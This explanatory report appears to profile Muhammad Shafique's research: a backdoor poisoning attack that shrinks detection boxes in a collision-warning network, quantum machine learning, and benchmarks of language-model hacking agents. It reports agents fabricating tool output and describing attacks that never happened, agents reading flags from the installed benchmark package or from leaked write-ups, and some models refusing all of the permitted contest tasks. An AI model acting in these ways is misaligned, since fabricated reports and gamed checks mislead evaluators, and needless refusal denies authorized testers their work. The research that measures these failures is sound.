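Collision warning systems often rely on radar or laser sensors, which are expensive. A camera and two neural networks can do a similar job for less. The first network draws a box around each vehicle ahead, and the second uses features such as the size of the box to estimate how far away the vehicle is.

Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) showed in *ShrinkBox* that someone who tampered with the first network's training data could make it learn to draw boxes slightly too small whenever a certain marker was in view, so that a car seemed farther away than it was. This is a backdoor attack, one of the threats that Shafique's 2021 overview had described in general terms.

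When Shahzad and colleagues tested the attack on recorded road images, it worked in 96 percent of the cases they matched, and the average error in distance rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. A car closing at 50 km/h covers 5.5 metres in 0.4 seconds. A warning delayed by that much could well matter, but they overstate the risk when they write that larger errors are guaranteed to cause accidents. Their experiment did not include a vehicle, and a driver or a second sensor might notice the danger.

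Their more important finding is that the standard tests missed the problem. The altered network behaves normally when the marker is absent, and object detection benchmarks measure whether a box is in about the right place and has the right label. A developer who downloaded the network and ran the usual benchmark would see almost no difference. Checking the final distance estimates would be a better test, provided the test data came from a trusted source.

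The weakness results partly from the effort to save energy. The distance network in this study needs 8.3 million operations per image, while one of the most efficient networks that estimate depth for the whole picture needs 11.6 billion, about 1,400 times as many. The small network needs so few operations because it relies on the boxes, which also leaves it little information for detecting when a box is wrong.

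### Quantum machine learning

A hybrid quantum neural network is an ordinary neural network in which a small quantum circuit replaces one or more layers. The circuit works on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Describing $n$ qubits in full takes $2^n$ numbers, so an ordinary computer can easily simulate a few but soon runs out of memory as more are added. Researchers hope to use these large state spaces to learn things that ordinary networks cannot learn efficiently.

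In *Computational Advantage in Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2024), Kashif, Marchisio and Shafique tested whether the quantum layer helps. They created 1,500 artificial data points in three intertwined spirals and made the task harder in steps by adding noise and increasing the number of input features from 10 to 110. At each step they looked for the ordinary network and the hybrid network that needed the least computation among those classifying at least 90 percent of the points correctly. The ordinary networks had up to three layers of up to ten units each, and the hybrid ones had three to five qubits.

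In their paper subtitled "Myth or Reality?", Kashif and colleagues favour the hybrid networks. At 110 features, the hybrids needed 7.5 percent fewer calculations and 42.3 percent fewer parameters than the ordinary networks. They also report that the hybrids' calculations increased by 53.1 percent between the easiest and hardest tasks, compared with 88.1 percent for the ordinary networks.

These growth figures seem to be increases divided by the final value, not the starting one. The better hybrid design kept three qubits throughout, and the layer that feeds them has 33 parameters for 10 features and 333 for 110. The rest of the network adds about 30 by a rough count, so the total grows almost sixfold, yet the reported increase is 81.4 percent. Dividing by the final value gives nearly that number. If the other figures were calculated the same way, 53.1 percent means that the hybrids' calculations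 roughly doubled, and 88.1 percent that those of the ordinary networks grew more than eightfold. On either reading, the ordinary networks needed fewer calculations at 10 features, and the hybrids needed fewer only as the task became harder.

It is unclear whether any of this advantage is quantum. Kashif and colleagues simulated the quantum layers on ordinary computers. They argue that if the hybrids do better despite the extra computation simulation requires, the benefit probably comes from the quantum part and may grow on real quantum hardware. But three qubits take only eight numbers to describe, so the simulated layer is itself a small ordinary program, and any benefit it gives is available without quantum hardware. A circuit that encodes its inputs as angles also produces sines and cosines, which suit spirals well, so ordinary networks with sine and cosine units would have been a fairer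 comparison.

The lab's later work leaves the same doubt. Elnakhal and colleagues designed hybrid networks for a quantum processor that computes with light. Their search evolved 20 candidates over 30 generations, out of about 37 billion possible designs. The best design correctly classified 98.78 percent of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST image collection. Ordinary networks passed 99 percent on MNIST in the 1990s. The hybrid scored 0.83 percentage points higher than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. The quantum circuit alone reached only 29 percent, so most of the accuracy came from the ordinary layers around it.

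These results also came from simulation. Elnakhal and colleagues estimate that the real processor would need 149 milliseconds per image, with the quantum part taking more than 98 percent of the time. On present hardware, a gain of less than one point does not justify that much processing time. In the wider field, *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a review from August, treats it as an open question whether a quantum advantage can extend to everyday data.

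### How closely the lines fit together

In his 2024 talk, Shafique presented energy efficiency and security as a single problem that hardware and software must solve together. The individual papers usually address only part of it. Basit and colleagues measured accuracy and delay but did not test the arm against faults or attacks. Putra and colleagues measured memory and power, and Shahzad and colleagues studied an attack.

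Some work combines them. In 2022 Putra, Hanif and Shafique published a method for protecting spiking-network chips from soft errors, which Shafique's group had studied at KIT. In 2025 Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique wrote two papers on defending low-precision networks against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a vision system. Such combinations are worth studying because the aims can conflict, as they do in the lightweight distance network.

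Quantum machine learning is closer to the lab's other work in its methods than in its purpose. Kashif and colleagues looked for the network that used the fewest resources while still being accurate enough, much as Basit and colleagues did for the arm. But the light-based processor has detectors that need cooling to within a few degrees of absolute zero, so it won't be used in a prosthesis soon. The lab's job advertisement doesn't mention quantum computing, but 7 of the 24 conference papers that dblp lists for Shafique in 2025 are about it, more than are about spiking networks.

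## What has he contributed to testing the hacking ability of language models?

Since 2024, Shafique has co-authored papers presenting tests and agents for offensive security, the practice of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, with permission, to test them. The agents are language models that can run tools, read the output and choose their next step. The papers test how far such agents get without human help on tasks from contests that security enthusiasts have played since the 1990s.

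### Why contests suit automatic testing

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, each challenge is a program, website or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness. Solving it reveals a hidden text string, the flag, which the player submits for points. Flags are long and have a fixed format, so they are almost impossible to guess, and a computer can check an answer by comparing it with the correct flag. The challenges run in isolated containers, where an agent can attack them legally and repeatedly.

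Most challenges also take several steps. The agent has to look around, guess the weakness, write code to test the guess and try something else when that fails. The six usual categories are cryptography, forensics, web, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), binary exploitation (abusing errors in such a program) and miscellaneous.

### The group behind the series

The work comes mainly from one group at NYU Abu Dhabi and NYU Tandon. According to the NYU Tandon School of Engineering, Ramesh Karri chairs its department of electrical and computer engineering, and Farshad Khorrami is a professor there. Karri and Shafique jointly advise Minghao Shao, a doctoral student at Tandon who also holds a fellowship in Abu Dhabi. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of Tandon co-authored the early papers, and by 2026 listed XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, as an affiliation.

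Shao is first or joint first author of most of the papers. Shafique and Karri are listed at or near the end, where supervisors usually appear, so Shafique is best described as one of the senior collaborators on the series.

### From the first benchmark to CRAKEN

The series began in February 2024 with *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, in which Shao, Chen and colleagues tested language models on 26 challenges, with and without human help. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) followed a few months later with a public set of 200 challenges from past contests at CSAW, a student-run security event. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) report in *CRAKEN* that the group's first agent solved only 5 percent of them.

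The group built the EnIGMA agent with researchers at Tel Aviv, Princeton and Stanford to let language models use interactive tools such as debuggers, which stay open and wait for the next instruction. Security experts rely on these tools, but earlier agents could not operate them properly. EnIGMA gives the model text commands for them, and a second model summarises long output. In tests on 390 challenges from four benchmarks, EnIGMA solved more than three times as many as earlier agents, according to the NYU Tandon School of Engineering.

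In the tests, the researchers also found a failure they call "soliloquizing". An agent's working record is text that alternates between the model's commands and the computer's replies. Sometimes the model wrote the computer's reply itself, then continued from that made-up output. An agent that does this can describe an attack that never happened, so its own account is not enough to show that an attack took place.

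*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao et al., 2025) divides the work on each challenge among several agents, as human teams do. An auto-prompter inspects the challenge for up to five rounds and writes instructions suited to it. A planner then splits the problem into tasks and gives each one to a new executor, which starts with an empty history and returns only a summary. This keeps the planner's own history short, so the planner is less likely to lose track of the overall problem. The agents share a budget of $3 per challenge.

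CRAKEN adds to D-CIPHER a library of 1,298 write-ups in which contest players explain how they solved past challenges. When the planner hands over a task, the system searches the library, checks that the results are relevant and turns them into a hint. It then checks that the hint agrees with the source, and tries again if it doesn't. The library contains no write-ups from CSAW, because the test challenges come from there.

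The table gives the scores on NYU CTF Bench, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model.

| Agent | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| The group's first agent, rerun for the D-CIPHER paper | 13.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% |
| D-CIPHER without the planner | 14.0% |
| D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter | 22.0% |
| CRAKEN, ordinary search | 21.0% |
| CRAKEN, search that also follows links between concepts | 22.0% |

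Much of the progress came from better models. With a newer model, the first agent's score rose from 5 to 13 percent, almost matching EnIGMA's. On 50 challenges from the training site Hack The Box, it solved 38 percent and EnIGMA solved 26 percent. EnIGMA probably used an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its tools may still have helped, but they don't explain all of the threefold gain.

D-CIPHER has better evidence for its design, since Udeshi and colleagues ran it with parts removed. Its score fell by five percentage points without the planner. Removing the auto-prompter raised the score by three points, with most of the gain in binary exploitation, but lowered it on Cybench, another benchmark, from 22.5 to 20.0 percent.

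The case for CRAKEN's library is weaker. Shao and colleagues report a gain of three points over earlier work, but they compare CRAKEN's 22 percent with D-CIPHER's 19, not with the 22 that D-CIPHER had already reached. With GPT-4.1 as the model, adding the library lowered the score from 13.5 to 11.5 percent. These are also small differences for a test of this size. If the 200 challenges were a random sample, a score of 20 percent would have a standard error of

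$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points, about the size of the claimed gain.

Outside the group, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA to its division of labour. However, in *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran both agents with three models on 180 of the NYU challenges, allowing up to three attempts at each, and EnIGMA did better with every model, averaging 16.3 percent to D-CIPHER's 12.6. It is therefore unclear which design is better.

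*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a test that was cheaper to run and graded in more detail. Its challenge set, CTFTiny, consists of 50 NYU challenges that were neither trivial nor hopeless for earlier agents. Claude 4 Sonnet, running inside D-CIPHER, solved 38 of them (76 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 percent. These scores are not comparable with those on the full benchmark, because the selection removed many of the challenges that no agent could solve.

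A judge model credited partial progress by comparing each attempt with an expert's solution and marking six skills, such as understanding the weakness and adapting after a failure. The final mark is the average of the six. Gemini 2.5 Pro received higher marks than Flash despite solving fewer challenges, because its approach was more systematic. But the judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and another Claude model received the highest marks, so a second judge from a different company would have been a useful check.

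### CTFExplorer: forty services at once

In all these tests, the agent gets one challenge and is told where to look. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) instead puts 40 vulnerable web services, taken from six sources, on one virtual machine. The agent has to discover which services exist, what each one does and where it is weak. The project had an earlier name, CyberExplorer, in February 2026.

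Their own agent works in two stages. It first scans the machine and queues every service it finds. Teams of agents then work on several services in parallel. Each agent has a small budget and passes on what it learned, including what failed, to a supervisor that uses it to set the next agent's task. Agents review their progress at 50 and 80 percent of their budget and can request more. After three agents have failed on the same service, a critic can suggest a change of direction. The system abandons a service that keeps yielding nothing of interest.

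A separate program records the process. Agents label each finding with a level, from 0 for noticing a service to 4 for demonstrating the effect of an attack, and mark it as a guess or a confirmed fact. The program then compares these steps with a reference solution, which distinguishes a run that narrowly missed a flag from one that made no progress.

The main scores are precision, the share of submitted flags that are correct, and recall, the share of all 40 services for which the agent found the correct flag. Gemini 3 Pro submitted 13 flags, of which 11 were correct:

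$$\text{precision} = \frac{11}{13} = 84.6\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{11}{40} = 27.5\%$$

| Model | Flags submitted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 11 | 84.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 8 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 5 | 71.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7 | 5 | 71.4% | 12.5% |

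(In their text, Rani and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.5 with perfect precision, but their results table records one wrong flag.)

GPT-5.2 made no false claims but left 33 services unsolved, while Gemini 3 Pro solved the most but made two false claims. For someone testing their own network, low recall is probably worse than false alarms, because a person can quickly check an alarm but won't know about a weakness the agent missed. More rounds of interaction did not by themselves raise recall. Qwen 3.5 averaged 346 rounds, the most of any model, but found only five correct flags.

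In two further scenarios, the agent could reach an internal service only after breaking into a public one. The best models found two of the five flags and the others found one. None submitted a wrong flag, so the difficulty was in continuing after the first success.

CTFExplorer is closer to a real investigation than the earlier tests, but it measures how agents choose targets less directly than its description suggests. The queue eventually sends a team to every service, and each team works only on the service it receives, so the agents mostly decide when to give up rather than where to begin. The results also don't include a run of the same models on the same services one at a time, which would show how much harder the combined setting is.

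### Scores from newer models

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models on 39 Cybench challenges in July 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent at $1.16 per solved challenge, whereas D-CIPHER had solved 22.5 percent on Cybench in early 2025. GPT-5.5 ran in a simple loop with a command line and Python, so a high score no longer requires an elaborate team of agents.

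Some of the newer models scored badly because they refused. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4 percent. These scores reflect the companies' restrictions rather than the models' abilities.

### Human, automated and mixed teams

The group also runs a contest at CSAW in which teams solve challenges with the help of language models. Xi, Shao and colleagues analysed the 2025 edition in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Teams in the standard track had ten days for 16 challenges and chose how much to automate.

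| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| An agent works alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Mixed | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

Automation helped most where progress depends on many quick trials. In reverse engineering, the two automated teams solved nothing, while mixed teams solved 44 percent and human-directed teams 12 percent. This may mean that people are still useful for interpreting an unfamiliar program, but only five teams used agents, so the evidence is weak.

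Xi and colleagues warn about the small groups and about selection bias, since a team that can build its own agent probably already knows more about security. They also found that most people who directed a model gave it little guidance. In 29 of 48 conversations the model led the problem-solving, and those conversations averaged fewer than two rounds.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) found similar results in an independent study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran autonomous agents on the 17 new challenges of a live university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96 in model fees and would have come second. Human players with an AI assistant often lost time because of vague prompts and missing context, which an agent working alone avoids.

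### Objections

Contests differ from real attacks because a challenge has a known solution, usually a small target, and no defender who might notice the intruder. Udeshi concedes in the NYU Tandon School of Engineering's article that CTFs are not true security problems, but calls them "very good simulations". Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over. Lee and colleagues note that XBOW's agent reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of real flaws. But that is only one commercial system, and a benchmark score can't predict how an agent would fare against a defended network.

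Contests also leave out parts of hacking that are hard to turn into challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an event where the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The three that AI did not solve involved a huge file, a physical games console and talking the organisers into something.

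A second worry is that models may already know the answers, since solutions to old challenges are widely published online and therefore probably in training data. Lee and colleagues tested EnIGMA and D-CIPHER in five live contests with new challenges. The average score was 6.3 percent, against 14.4 percent on NYU CTF Bench. When they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its score on the benchmark rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent, partly because it copied published solutions. In one case it installed the software package that distributes the benchmark and read the flag from it.

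Memory may not explain the whole gap between live and old challenges, because the live ones may have been harder. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. When they told D-CIPHER not to use prior knowledge of a challenge, the share it solved fell from 13.6 to 9.7 percent, but the instruction might also have discouraged legitimate reasoning. The three models ranked in the same order in both settings, so the benchmark may still be useful for comparing models even if it exaggerates their absolute ability.

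The group itself took up the problem that a flag does not show how the agent obtained it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, with Shafique among the authors, examined the complete records of six newer models on 240 challenges. Two judge models from different companies looked for the step at which an attack really took place, and where the flag first appeared. Of 1,056 recovered flags:

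- 72.9 percent followed an attack that the agent had carried out
- 10.9 percent came from reasoning that human reviewers confirmed, without a visible attack
- 16.2 percent had neither kind of support

In most of the unsupported cases, 151 of them, the flag had been left exposed. In only 17 had the model remembered it or looked it up. Among the cases that the judges could identify, careless challenge design was therefore a bigger problem for these agents than memorised answers. Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percent and changed their ranking on some benchmarks. The unsupported share was lowest on CTFTiny, at 8.6 percent, and highest on Cybench, at 31.0 percent.

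The Cybench result should be read with caution. The six models recovered a median of only 36 percent of its flags, far below the scores Kassianik and colleagues measured for some of the same models. In one run Milner and colleagues describe, the agent could not connect to its target, and then found a write-up of the solution in the organisers' public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If such faults were common, they would explain both the low score and the many shortcuts.

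The last objection is that attackers can also use these agents to find weaknesses, and the group has published the code of D-CIPHER and CRAKEN. The EnIGMA team acknowledged this risk and notified Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI of its results. It replies that defenders can use the same agents to find and repair flaws first. Public tests also let model developers and governments see how quickly models' hacking ability is growing.

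Telling the companies does not stop people from misusing the code they download. But the code adds less to the danger than it once did, because recent models need only a simple agent around them. The models themselves matter more, and refusals are only a partial safeguard. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4 percent of the Cybench challenges and never refused. On balance, the case for publishing the tests is strong, but the case for publishing complete agents is weaker because other researchers could compare models with a much simpler agent.

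### What can be attributed to Shafique himself

The papers have about a dozen authors each, so their remarks on misuse are the position of a team. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering's article on EnIGMA quotes Udeshi and Shao, but not Shafique, and credits the researchers as a group with acknowledging dual use. His co-authorship shows that he considers models' hacking ability worth measuring, but not how serious he thinks the risks of AI are or whether he wants governments to regulate it.
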